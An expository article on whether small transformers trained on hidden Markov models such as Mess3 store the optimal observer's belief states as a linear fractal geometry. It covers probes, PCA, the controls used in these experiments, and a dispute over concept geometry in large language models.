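# Testing theoretical predictions about the internal geometry of trained transformers

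## Transformers, hidden Markov models and how geometry is measured

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and arbitrary symbols in a small experiment. To compute these probabilities, the transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and changes that vector step by step. A vector of 64 numbers marks a point in a space of 64 dimensions, so running many sequences through a trained model produces a cloud of points. Several theories predict the shape of this cloud from the training data, before anyone looks inside the trained model.

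Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested one such prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, on sequences of the symbols A, B and C generated by Mess3, a random process that moves among three hidden states. An ideal observer who knew the process could work out from any sequence how probable each hidden state was. The three probabilities add up to one, so they fix a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Plotting that point for every sequence gives a fractal, with clusters inside clusters at ever smaller scales. The prediction was that this fractal would also appear in the model's vectors. They searched the model's 64-dimensional space for it and found a two-dimensional plane that showed nearly the same fractal. They had given each point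 a colour mixed according to its three probabilities, and the colours fell in the same places in both pictures.

### One token's path through a transformer

A single-layer model is easier to follow. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) trained several on Mess3 sequences, again with vectors of 64 numbers. Suppose such a model receives the sequence A, B, A, and consider what happens at the last position.

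The model first looks up a learned vector for the token A and adds a learned vector for the third position. The sum, called the embedding, is the starting value of the vector at this position, which is called the residual stream. Each later part of the model computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

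Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to get a query $q$ and a key $k$. For a destination position $d$ and a source position $s$ no later than $d$, the score is the dot product of the destination's query with the source's key, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of these vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

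$$A_{d,s} = \frac{e^{q_d \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{s' \le d} e^{q_d \cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d_h}}}$$

If the three scores at the last position were 0, 1 and 2, the weights would be about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The weights at each position are never negative and add up to one. The table of weights for all pairs of positions is called the attention pattern.

The pattern settles how much each source contributes. Two more learned matrices settle what it contributes. The value matrix $W_V$ maps the source's vector $x_s$ into the head's own smaller space, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the size of the stream. This gives the value-output vector $v_s = W_O W_V x_s$. The head's update at the destination is then a weighted sum:

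$$c_d = \sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\, v_s$$

In the example, $c_3 = 0.09\,v_1 + 0.24\,v_2 + 0.67\,v_3$, and the model adds $c_3$ to the stream at the third position. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the update is a weighted average of the value-output vectors. If those vectors sit at the corners of a triangle, every update from that head falls inside the triangle. A head also cannot subtract one of its value-output vectors, which matters for some processes. If a layer has several heads, each computes its own update and the layer adds them all.

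The next step is the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. In these models it expands the 64 numbers to 256, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (commonly one that sets negative numbers to zero), shrinks the result back to 64 and adds it to the stream. The nonlinear function lets the MLP bend the cloud of points, whereas attention, once its weights are fixed, can only scale and add vectors.

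The last step, the unembedding, takes the dot product of the final stream with one vector for each possible next token, then applies softmax to turn these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the matrices in many small steps (gradient descent) so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The training objective contains no term for hidden states or shapes. Larger models repeat the attention and MLP steps in many layers (GPT-3 has 96), and most also rescale the stream before each step (layer normalization).

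### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model, or HMM, moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens. The standard definition, as in *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017), uses one matrix for each token. The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$.

The Even Process, one of the examples in *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010), has two states and two tokens. With its one free parameter set to a half, the matrices are

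$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

From the first state, the process either emits a 0 and stays or emits a 1 and moves to the second state, with equal probability. From the second state, it always emits a 1 and returns to the first. The number of 1s between two consecutive 0s is therefore always even.

Adding the matrices gives $T$, the probabilities of moving between states whatever the token. Over a long run the process spends two thirds of its time in the first state and one third in the second. This stationary distribution, $\pi = (2/3, 1/3)$, is the one that $T$ leaves unchanged. To find the probability of a sequence, multiply $\pi$ by the matrices of its tokens in order and add up the entries of the result. For 0, 1, 1 the steps are

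$$(2/3,\ 1/3) \to (1/3,\ 0) \to (0,\ 1/6) \to (1/6,\ 0),$$

so the probability is 1/6. For 0, 1, 0 the last step gives $(0, 0)$, and the sequence never occurs. The vectors along the way, rescaled so that their entries add up to one, are the belief states of an ideal observer.

No fixed window of recent tokens is always enough to predict even this tiny process well. After a 1, the next token depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, and the run of 1s can be any length. A good predictor therefore has to keep track of that parity.

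HMMs suit this research because the right answer can be computed exactly. Shai and colleagues note that any collection of token sequences can be treated as the output of some HMM, provided the HMM may have infinitely many states and its statistics may change over time. This helps little in practice with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the matrices for such an HMM. The experiments by Shai and colleagues used HMMs with three to five states and two or three tokens.

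### From a cloud of points to a number

Piotrowski and colleagues ran every sequence of up to ten tokens through their models. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 88,572 such sequences. Each gives one point in 64 dimensions after the attention step and another after the MLP. To see a shape in these points, one has to choose a flat slice of the space to look at.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the slice from the points alone. It centres the cloud at zero, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The share of variance in the first few directions shows how flat the cloud is. In one of the models that Piotrowski and colleagues trained, two directions out of 64 account for 89 percent of the variance after attention, and three account for almost 99 percent. After the MLP,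 the figures are 77 and 98 percent. Since the predicted triangle is flat, it can account for at most 77 percent of the variance in that final cloud, and the rest must come from something else in the model's activations.

PCA can also test a predicted number of dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) count the components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance and compare that count with what rival theories predict.

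A linear probe uses the theory's prediction to choose the slice. Let $a_i$ be the model's vector for sequence $i$, and $b_i$ the predicted point, such as the three probabilities in the Mess3 triangle. The probe approximates $b_i$ by $Wa_i + c$, where the matrix $W$ and constant vector $c$ are usually chosen to minimize the mean squared error, the average of $\lVert b_i - (Wa_i + c)\rVert^2$ over all sequences. In the 2024 experiment, the error for the Mess3 fractal was about 0.0004, in a triangle whose coordinates run from zero to one.

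Mean squared error depends on the units and spread of the targets. R² removes this dependence by dividing the error by the variance of the targets and subtracting the result from one. Suppose the true values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the probe predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean squared error is 0.0067 and the variance is 0.107, so R² is about 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe can find a shape that PCA misses because it lies in directions of small variance. But a probe has many adjustable numbers, which may account for some of its success.

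### Why theory fixes a shape only up to a linear map

Two models can make identical predictions with quite different numbers in their vectors. Every part of a transformer takes its input from the residual stream through one matrix and adds its output through another. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and all those matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Apart from the rescaling steps, the same is true of stretching and slanting the space. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing each vector $x$ by $Mx$ and each input matrix $W$ by $WM^{-1}$ changes nothing, because $WM^{-1}Mx = Wx$. A theory about optimal prediction alone therefore does not determine which of these versions training will produce.

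A linear map keeps straight lines straight and midpoints in the middle. If it is invertible, it also keeps the number of dimensions and the nesting of clusters in a fractal. It can change lengths and angles, so a circle may become an ellipse. Predicting a true circle, or planes at right angles to each other, is therefore stronger than predicting a shape up to a linear map, and a probe that can stretch the space cannot be used to test the predicted lengths and angles.

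*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theorem from earlier work that comes close to showing that good prediction guarantees a linear match. It covers models that score the next token by a dot product, as the unembedding does. Suppose two such models have vectors with the same number of dimensions and give exactly the same probabilities for every input. If the final vectors and the differences between the token vectors both span the whole space, then an invertible linear map takes the final vectors of one model to those of the other.

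A model with three tokens and 64 dimensions fails that condition, because the differences between three token vectors span at most two dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the result without the condition, in which the two models have to match only in the part of their vectors that affects the output. The requirement of exactly equal probabilities is harder to relax. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can make arbitrarily close predictions, by the usual measure, while their vectors stay far from any linear relation.

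So a linear match between theory and model is an experimental finding, not a guaranteed result. Shai and colleagues (2024) mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves one of their test processes perfectly, but its vectors do not represent the belief states linearly.

### Present, predicted, used

A claim that a shape is present in a model's vectors requires no theory. Other researchers had found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, and Shai and colleagues proposed, as future work, to explain that circle. But such a claim does require a null model, a comparison case such as shuffled labels or an untrained network, because a search through 64 dimensions can turn up patterns by chance.

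The claim that a theory predicted the shape is stronger. It requires deriving the shape from the training process, and perhaps the architecture, without adjusting anything to fit the trained model. The Mess3 fractal meets this requirement because it follows from the HMM's matrices. The researchers fitted the linear map afterwards, so the theory predicts how the points lie relative to one another, but not where they lie in the 64 dimensions. An intricate fractal is also a stronger test than a few separate clusters, which many theories would predict.

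Neither claim establishes that the model uses the shape in its computation. Shai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had not directly tested whether their transformer uses the belief states to carry out Bayesian updating. In larger language models, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found information in the early layers that the later computation bypassed. To test for use, one can move the vector inside the model from one predicted point to another and see whether the output probabilities change as the theory requires. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with the 2024 Mess3 network. An ordinary probe recovered the belief states almost perfectly, but moving the vector along the directions it found barely changed the output. A probe with a penalty on large weights found other directions, and moving the vector along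 those changed the output much as the theory predicts.

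## The geometry that optimal prediction implies

The triangle and its fractal come from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what an observer must remember about a process to predict it as well as possible. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, the physicist Paul Riechers traced the field to chaos theory, where even someone who knows a system's exact equations can forecast it only so far ahead. For an HMM, the corresponding observer knows all the matrices and sees every token but never the hidden state.

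### Updating a belief

Write the observer's belief as a row vector $\eta$, with one probability for each hidden state. When token $x$ arrives, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Entry $j$ of $\eta T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process emits $x$ and lands in state $j$. The denominator adds these entries up, which gives the probability of $x$ itself. Dividing one by the other is Bayes' rule. Before the first token, the observer's belief is the stationary distribution $\pi$.

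The belief states are the hidden states of a second HMM, called the mixed-state presentation in computational mechanics. From belief $\eta$, this HMM emits token $x$ with probability $\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$ and moves to $\eta'$. The current belief and the emitted token determine the next belief, whereas in the original HMM the same state and token can lead to several different states.

Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle, and the observer starts by giving each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the observer gives probability 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the next token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, and from then on the observer knows the place in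 the cycle. The mixed-state presentation has seven belief states, three of which are the corners of the triangle.

### Mess3 worked through

Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield introduced Mess3 in 2017. With $\beta = (1-\alpha)/2$ and $y = 1-2x$, each of the three matrices that Piotrowski and colleagues give for it is a product of two simpler ones. For token $z$,

$$T^{(z)} = \begin{pmatrix} y & x & x \\ x & y & x \\ x & x & y \end{pmatrix} D^{(z)},$$

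where $D^{(z)}$ has zeros off its diagonal. The diagonal entries are $(\alpha, \beta, \beta)$ for token 0, $(\beta, \alpha, \beta)$ for token 1 and $(\beta, \beta, \alpha)$ for token 2.

The process first stays in its current state with probability $y$ or moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$. It then emits the resulting state's token with probability $\alpha$ or each of the other tokens with probability $\beta$.

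Take $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, so that $\beta = 0.2$ and $y = 0.7$. Then

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0.03 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.14 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.03 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three states are symmetric, so the observer starts at $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, the centre of the triangle. If the first token is 0, multiplying by $T^{(0)}$ gives $(0.2,\ 0.067,\ 0.067)$. These entries sum to 1/3, the probability of seeing a 0, and dividing by 1/3 gives the new belief $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. A second 0 gives $(0.288, 0.052, 0.052)$, which sums to 0.392, so the belief becomes $(0.735, 0.133, 0.133)$. The second 0 moves the belief less than the first did because the observer considered it more likely, with probability 0.392 rather than 1/3.

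If the second token is 1 instead, the belief becomes $(0.316, 0.513, 0.171)$. The same two tokens in the opposite order give $(0.513, 0.316, 0.171)$, so token counts alone don't determine the belief. The more recent token has more influence because the process has had less time to move away from the state that token indicated.

### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Each Mess3 update has two parts. The first accounts for the fact that the process may have moved since the last token, which shifts every belief toward the centre. With these parameters, a probability $p$ becomes $0.15 + 0.55p$. The second uses the token as evidence, which shifts the belief toward that token's corner. Together they map the whole triangle into a smaller one inside it. For token 0, the smaller triangle has corners at $(0.875, 0.063, 0.063)$, $(0.346, 0.538, 0.115)$ and $(0.346, 0.115, 0.538)$. Tokens 1 and 2 give triangles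 of the same shape, rotated toward the other two corners.

Any sequence can come before a final 0, so the beliefs that pasts ending in 0 can produce form a shrunken, slightly distorted copy of the entire set of beliefs. The same is true for pasts ending in 1 and in 2. The whole set therefore consists of three smaller copies of itself, plus the starting point. Each copy contains three smaller copies, one for each possible second-to-last token, and so on. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the three smaller triangles overlap, so the copies need not be separate.

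The repeating process above has no fractal because its observer soon becomes certain of the state. In Mess3, every state can emit every token, so the observer never becomes certain and the number of belief states is infinite.

When Shai and colleagues first posted their result online, a commenter suspected that the fractal was mostly an artefact of how they had drawn the data. Shai replied that a single linear projection of the residual stream produces the picture, and that randomly chosen HMMs often have fractal belief sets too. Both points seem right, and they also show that the fractal itself needs little explanation, since any system that stores the three probabilities accurately and linearly will display it. It is still unclear why a transformer should store them at all, and why it should do so linearly.

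### Which pasts a predictor must keep apart

The argument that low loss implies this geometry has three premises: a good predictor must distinguish pasts that have different futures, the network must store those distinctions somewhere, and it will store them linearly.

Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the basic results behind the first premise in *Computational Mechanics* (2001). They assign two pasts to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after either one. For stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, they proved that knowing the causal state is as useful for prediction as knowing the entire past. Any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well may split causal states but cannot merge them, except for pasts that have probability zero. Merging pasts from different causal states makes the prediction a mixture of their different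 distributions over futures, and such a mixture is more uncertain than its components are on average.

These theorems concern futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that if only the next few tokens matter, a predictor can merge pasts whose futures differ only further ahead without predicting any worse. This is a problem for the argument, because a language model's training scores each position only on the next token. In the repeating process, a past of 0, 1 and a past of 1, 0 both make the next token a fair coin flip, but they differ in what can follow it. After 0, 1, the next token is the random bit, and a 0 must follow it. After 1, 0, the observer does not yet know the place in the cycle, and if the next token is 0, a 1 must follow.

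Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* that if a predictor's internal state always gives the best possible next-token probabilities, it also gives the best possible probabilities for the whole future, provided that the current state and the next token together determine the next state. The proof repeats the same step as far ahead as needed: the state gives the probabilities for the next token, and that token determines the state used to predict the one after it.

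### Where a network must store the distinctions

A recurrent neural network meets the condition. It reads one token at a time, and its only memory is the hidden vector it carries forward. If it gave the pasts "01" and "10" the same vector, it could not separate them later and would predict the following tokens badly. It is therefore a theorem that the hidden vector of a recurrent network with the lowest possible loss separates all pasts with different futures. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that next-token probabilities alone are not enough memory for repeated prediction.

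A transformer does not meet the condition on updating, because at each new position attention can access all the earlier positions, whose embeddings still carry the tokens. A transformer could therefore drop a distinction at one position and work it out again at the next. In 2024 Shai and colleagues called the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and hypothesized that everything needed to predict the whole future is present at each position, somewhere across the layers. Later accounts are often less careful. Piotrowski and colleagues write that the 2024 work showed that transformers must represent the whole future, and Riechers told Filan that optimal next-token prediction implies optimal prediction of everything after it, without mentioning the condition.

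This difficulty does not arise for Mess3, because the next-token probabilities determine the belief. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the probability that the next token is 0 equals $0.26 + 0.22\,\eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is the belief in the first state. The other two tokens follow the same formula, so the belief can be calculated from the three token probabilities. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), which also uses Mess3, can therefore say that optimal prediction requires computing the belief distribution, and this holds for any architecture. For the same reason, Mess3 cannot show whether a transformer keeps more information than predicting the next token requires. Testing that requires a process in which different beliefs give the same next-token probabilities.

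*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports a test of this kind on random walks over a square grid. In the simplest version, the walker must return to its starting point after exactly 20 steps. The walker's current position and the number of steps taken determine the probabilities for the rest of the walk, but predicting only the next step requires less information. In another version, obstacles give three different positions the same next-step probabilities. The transformers reached the lowest possible loss, and their residual stream just after attention represented both the position and the number of steps taken. This supports the storage hypothesis, although the problem is very small.

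The theorems also assume exact optimality, but real networks are only close to optimal. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on several small processes and found that the loss at each position approached the lowest value that the mixed-state presentation allows. This is good evidence that the networks predict nearly optimally, but the loss can be weak evidence about what they store. For Mess3 with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the lowest possible loss is 1.585 bits for the first token and 1.574 for the second. Even an observer who was told the hidden state before each step could not get below 1.519. A model could therefore ignore the past completely and still come within 0.07 bits per token of the lowest possible loss.

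*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) contains theorems that allow for such imperfection. They treat prediction as a series of yes-or-no bets and show that an agent with low average regret, meaning its bets fall only slightly short of the best possible ones on average, can only rarely choose the wrong side. If enough of the bets have lopsided odds, the agent's memory must distinguish pasts that call for different bets. But the theorems assume a family of prediction tasks that depend on the agent's actions, which demands more than next-token training does. They would also guarantee few distinctions in memory in a case like this one, where the odds are never very lopsided.

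### Why linear storage is a separate assumption

These theorems establish which pasts must have different internal states, but not where the vectors for those states should lie. A network could represent each belief state with a randomly chosen vector and still keep every necessary distinction.

There is some reason to expect a linear arrangement. The probability that a string of tokens $w$ comes next is $\eta T^{(w)}\mathbf{1}$, where $T^{(w)}$ is the product of the matrices for its tokens. This is linear in $\eta$, so a network that represents $\eta$ linearly can compute the probability of any future string with one dot product, and pasts with similar futures will have nearby vectors.

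But a transformer's last step applies softmax, so the final layer must linearly encode the logarithms of the next-token probabilities (up to a shared constant). In Mess3, these logarithms form a bent version of the belief triangle. The bend is mild at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, where each probability stays between 0.26 and 0.48. It is stronger at $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, the values in the 2024 experiment, where the probabilities range from 0.11 to 0.77. A network with optimal output must therefore have a close approximation of the fractal in its final layer, but not necessarily the exact fractal.

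The transformer with hand-set weights rules out any general proof that optimal prediction requires a transformer to represent belief states linearly. Rick Goldstein built it at a research hackathon in June 2024 to predict the Random-Random-XOR process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states. Shai and colleagues report that the network predicts it perfectly without representing those belief states linearly.

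Other trained networks also suggest that the coordinates are not fixed in advance. In the grid-walk transformers, a linear probe after attention recovered the two position coordinates divided by time, and the logarithm of time. These carry the same information as position and time but are not a linear function of them. Recurrent networks reached the same loss on the walks and had to track the same information, but did not represent it in a separate stage. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) likewise stresses that training on prediction does not guarantee simple, low-dimensional representations, and finds that they appear more reliably when networks predict further ahead.

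### Choosing among infinitely many generators

A network is trained only on tokens, and infinitely many HMMs generate the same token sequences with the same probabilities. For example, one of Mess3's three states can be split into two copies that behave identically, with a coin flip deciding which copy the process enters. The token probabilities stay the same, but the HMM now has four states, so its beliefs lie in a tetrahedron instead of a triangle. This raises the question of which shape to look for in the network.

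In this case the choice hardly matters. The observer always gives the two copies equal probability, so the beliefs lie on a flat slice of the tetrahedron, and a linear map turns that slice back into the original triangle. The choice matters more for other redundant HMMs. As Riechers and colleagues note, two different beliefs about such an HMM can imply identical predictions about the whole future. Nothing in the training data would then lead a network to represent them differently.

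We can describe each past without choosing an HMM by listing the probabilities of all possible future strings given that past. Each entry in this infinite list is $\eta T^{(w)}\mathbf{1}$, which is linear in the belief state $\eta$, so the belief states of every HMM for the process map linearly onto the same set of lists. The smallest generator is the one for which this map loses no information, so its belief geometry is the geometry of the lists, up to a linear map. This generator needs as many dimensions as there are linearly independent lists. Mess3 has three, so the familiar three-state HMM is already minimal.

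Minimal here refers to the smallest model that generates the data, which can be very different from the smallest model that predicts it. The smallest predictor has one state for each causal state, and Mess3 has infinitely many causal states. If these states were the corners of the simplex, an observer with a long enough past would always be at a corner, and no fractal would appear. The theory's prediction therefore depends on expressing the predictor's beliefs in the generator's coordinates.

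An ordinary HMM sometimes needs more states than there are independent lists, because its matrices cannot contain negative numbers. Shai and colleagues (2026) therefore use generalized HMMs, which drop this restriction and include quantum generators as a special case. The latent vector of a generalized HMM need not be a list of probabilities, but the update rule has the same form. The rule rescales the vector at every step, so a generator with $d$ latent dimensions yields a geometry of at most $d-1$ dimensions.

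## Testing a predicted shape with a linear probe

A linear probe is enough to look for the Mess3 triangle in a trained network, but showing that the triangle comes from the network rather than the probe is harder.

### The 2024 Mess3 experiment

Shai and colleagues generated their data with $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, so the process stays in its state nine times out of ten and the token matches the state 85 percent of the time. A single token moves the observer's belief from the centre of the triangle to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a second identical token moves it to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). The beliefs therefore cluster closer to the corners than in the earlier example.

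Each layer of the transformer had one attention head with 8-dimensional queries and keys. The researchers trained it on a million batches of 64 freshly generated sequences, each ten tokens long. Only 59,049 such sequences exist, so the network saw each one about a thousand times on average. The experiment therefore shows what a network stores about familiar sequences but provides little evidence about new ones.

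They then ran every possible sequence through the trained network and recorded the residual stream at every position, after the last layer but before the final layer normalization. They fitted a linear probe from these vectors to the true beliefs for all 88,572 pasts.

The probe's mean squared error was 0.0004, or 0.0003 with the vectors taken after the final normalization. For comparison, the squared distance from the centre of the triangle to the belief after one token is 0.40.

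### What the controls exclude

The architecture or the random starting weights might produce the fractal without any learning. To check, Shai and colleagues repeated the regression on copies of the network saved during training. The fractal sharpened gradually, and the regression error fell along with the prediction loss. Training must therefore have produced the fine detail, though a coarse version of the triangle could have been there from the start.

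The regression might also have overfitted, using its 195 adjustable numbers to match accidents of the particular points it was given. To check, the researchers fitted the map on a random 20 percent of the data and tested it on the other 80 percent, repeating this a thousand times. The error stayed about the same, which is not surprising, since even 20 percent of the pasts gives about 90 points for each adjustable number.

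A third worry is that, with 64 dimensions to work with, a linear regression can find a projection of the activations that resembles any target. To test this, they kept the same set of beliefs but assigned them to sequences at random, again a thousand times. The regression then sent every point to the centre of the triangle, because the average target is the best guess when the activations carry no information about the target.

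Dai and colleagues ran the same check on their probes of language models. They point out that a high score on held-out data does not by itself rule out a probe that could fit any target.

Shuffling is a lenient test, however. With random targets, a regression on 64 numbers and 88,572 points explains on average less than 0.1 percent of the variance. A network that stored only the most recent token would easily explain more. The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the activations and the beliefs are related, but not that the relation is close or that the network learned it.

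### How much a probe can memorize

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a stricter kind of shuffling. They probed ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word goes with which tag.

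A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so the added flexibility barely improved accuracy on the real task but let the probe learn random labels nearly as well as real ones. In a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

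Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Dropout, a common way to limit a network's flexibility by randomly switching off units, did not reliably increase it. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units increased selectivity, because the score on random tags fell to 80.6 percent while the score on real tags stayed at 97.2 percent.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this method's assumption that random tags cannot be encoded in the representation. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.48 percent on random tags even though other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The doubt seems justified, because a vector that identifies the word already contains everything needed to look up its tag. A high control score therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily the input can be identified from the vectors.

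The equivalent control for an HMM would give each belief state a random position and use that position for every past that leads to it. A linear probe could fit these random positions if there were few enough belief states. A linear map with a constant term can send 65 points in 64 dimensions to any 65 targets, unless the points all lie in a lower-dimensional flat space. The Random-Random-XOR process has only 36 belief states, so if a network gave each one its own vector, a linear probe could probably arrange them in any shape. In Mess3, nearly every past has its own belief, and a probe with 195 adjustable numbers cannot put tens of thousands of points in arbitrary positions.

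### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in neural networks. In one example, a probe on the activations of a language model with random weights classified film reviews as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network, because an effect can be large compared with chance and still be no larger than in an untrained network.

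This could happen with belief states. Even with random weights, the residual stream contains the embedding of the current token, and attention mixes in the earlier ones. The belief depends mostly on recent tokens. In Mess3 with the 2024 parameters, the last token alone accounts for 86 percent of the variance in the belief after two tokens. A probe could therefore reach an R² of 0.86 on those two-token pasts even if the network did no belief updating.

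*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) made this comparison using HMMs with four states and six tokens. The three versions of the process differed in how clearly a token revealed the state. X trained small two-layer transformers until their loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible (a nat is about 1.44 bits), then fitted linear probes to predict the exact beliefs. The errors below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another, so lower is better.

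| How clearly tokens reveal the state | R², trained network | Error, trained network | Error, untrained network | Error, last four tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.777 | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.000401 |

Probes on the trained networks did not reliably outperform probes on the untrained ones, even though the R² values were high. A probe given only the last four tokens, with no network involved, did as well or better.

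In the process with the least revealing tokens, even an observer who knew the hidden state would predict only about 0.019 nats better than one who knew just the overall token frequencies. A network could therefore meet X's stopping rule without using the past at all, which explains the result for that process. It does not explain the other two rows, where the past matters more. In the middle case, a different measurement did separate the trained networks from the untrained ones. X sorted the activations into four clusters and estimated how often each cluster followed another. These estimates were closer to the true state transitions in the trained networks (a divergence of 0.221) than in the untrained ones (0.271).

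These findings weaken arguments based on a high R² alone, but they do not overturn the Mess3 result. X's networks trained on 1,200 sequences, for at most 30 passes, while the Mess3 network trained on 64 million sequences. The Mess3 error is also much too small to be explained by a simple memory of recent tokens. A probe given only the last token would produce three points instead of a fractal, and its mean squared error on two-token pasts would be about 0.06, compared with the reported 0.0004.

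### Right angles by chance

Chance is an even greater concern when a theory predicts angles, because two random directions in $n$ dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them has a mean of zero, which corresponds to a right angle, and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.022 in 2,048.

A dispute about language models shows how hard it can be to choose the right comparison. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for vectors that represent concepts such as "animal". Adding the "animal" vector to the final residual stream should make animal words more likely without changing their relative odds, so the vector must have the same dot product with the unembedding vector of every animal word. The difference between the "mammal" and "animal"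 vectors must therefore be perpendicular to the "animal" vector.

They tested this in Gemma-2B, a Google model whose vectors have 2,048 numbers. They used 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They first whitened the unembedding vectors, which means stretching the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. The cosines were close to zero, as predicted.

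Critics then ran the same code on categories that should have no such structure. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and a longer follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, report the same right angles for lists of unrelated objects. The follow-up finds them even with random unembedding vectors, and attributes them to high dimension and to whitening, which pushes the word vectors towards right angles with one another.

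The overlap between the categories matters more than high dimension. Suppose that all word vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and that each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If a parent category has three words and its child has one of them, the parent's dot product with the child is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The step from parent to child is then exactly perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words mean. High dimension alone cannot explain this right angle, because the prediction concerns the difference between two vectors. If "mammal" and "animal" were unrelated random vectors of equal length, the step from "animal" to "mammal" would have a cosine of about −0.71 with "animal", not zero.

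Park agreed in an online reply that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the revised paper adds several. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the right angles remained, as the overlap argument implies. They then estimated each category from its own random sample of 70 percent of its words, so that a parent's sample no longer included all the words in its child's. The cosine then moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

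This is good evidence that the right angles reflect meaning as well as overlap. Words in a category share something that carries over to words left out of the estimate. But this evidence has two limits. If category vectors are averages, a parent is the weighted average of its children, so the deviations from a right angle must partly cancel across siblings, and the informative result is how close each individual pair's deviation is to zero. The right angles also disappear without whitening, so they depend on the chosen coordinates as well as the model.

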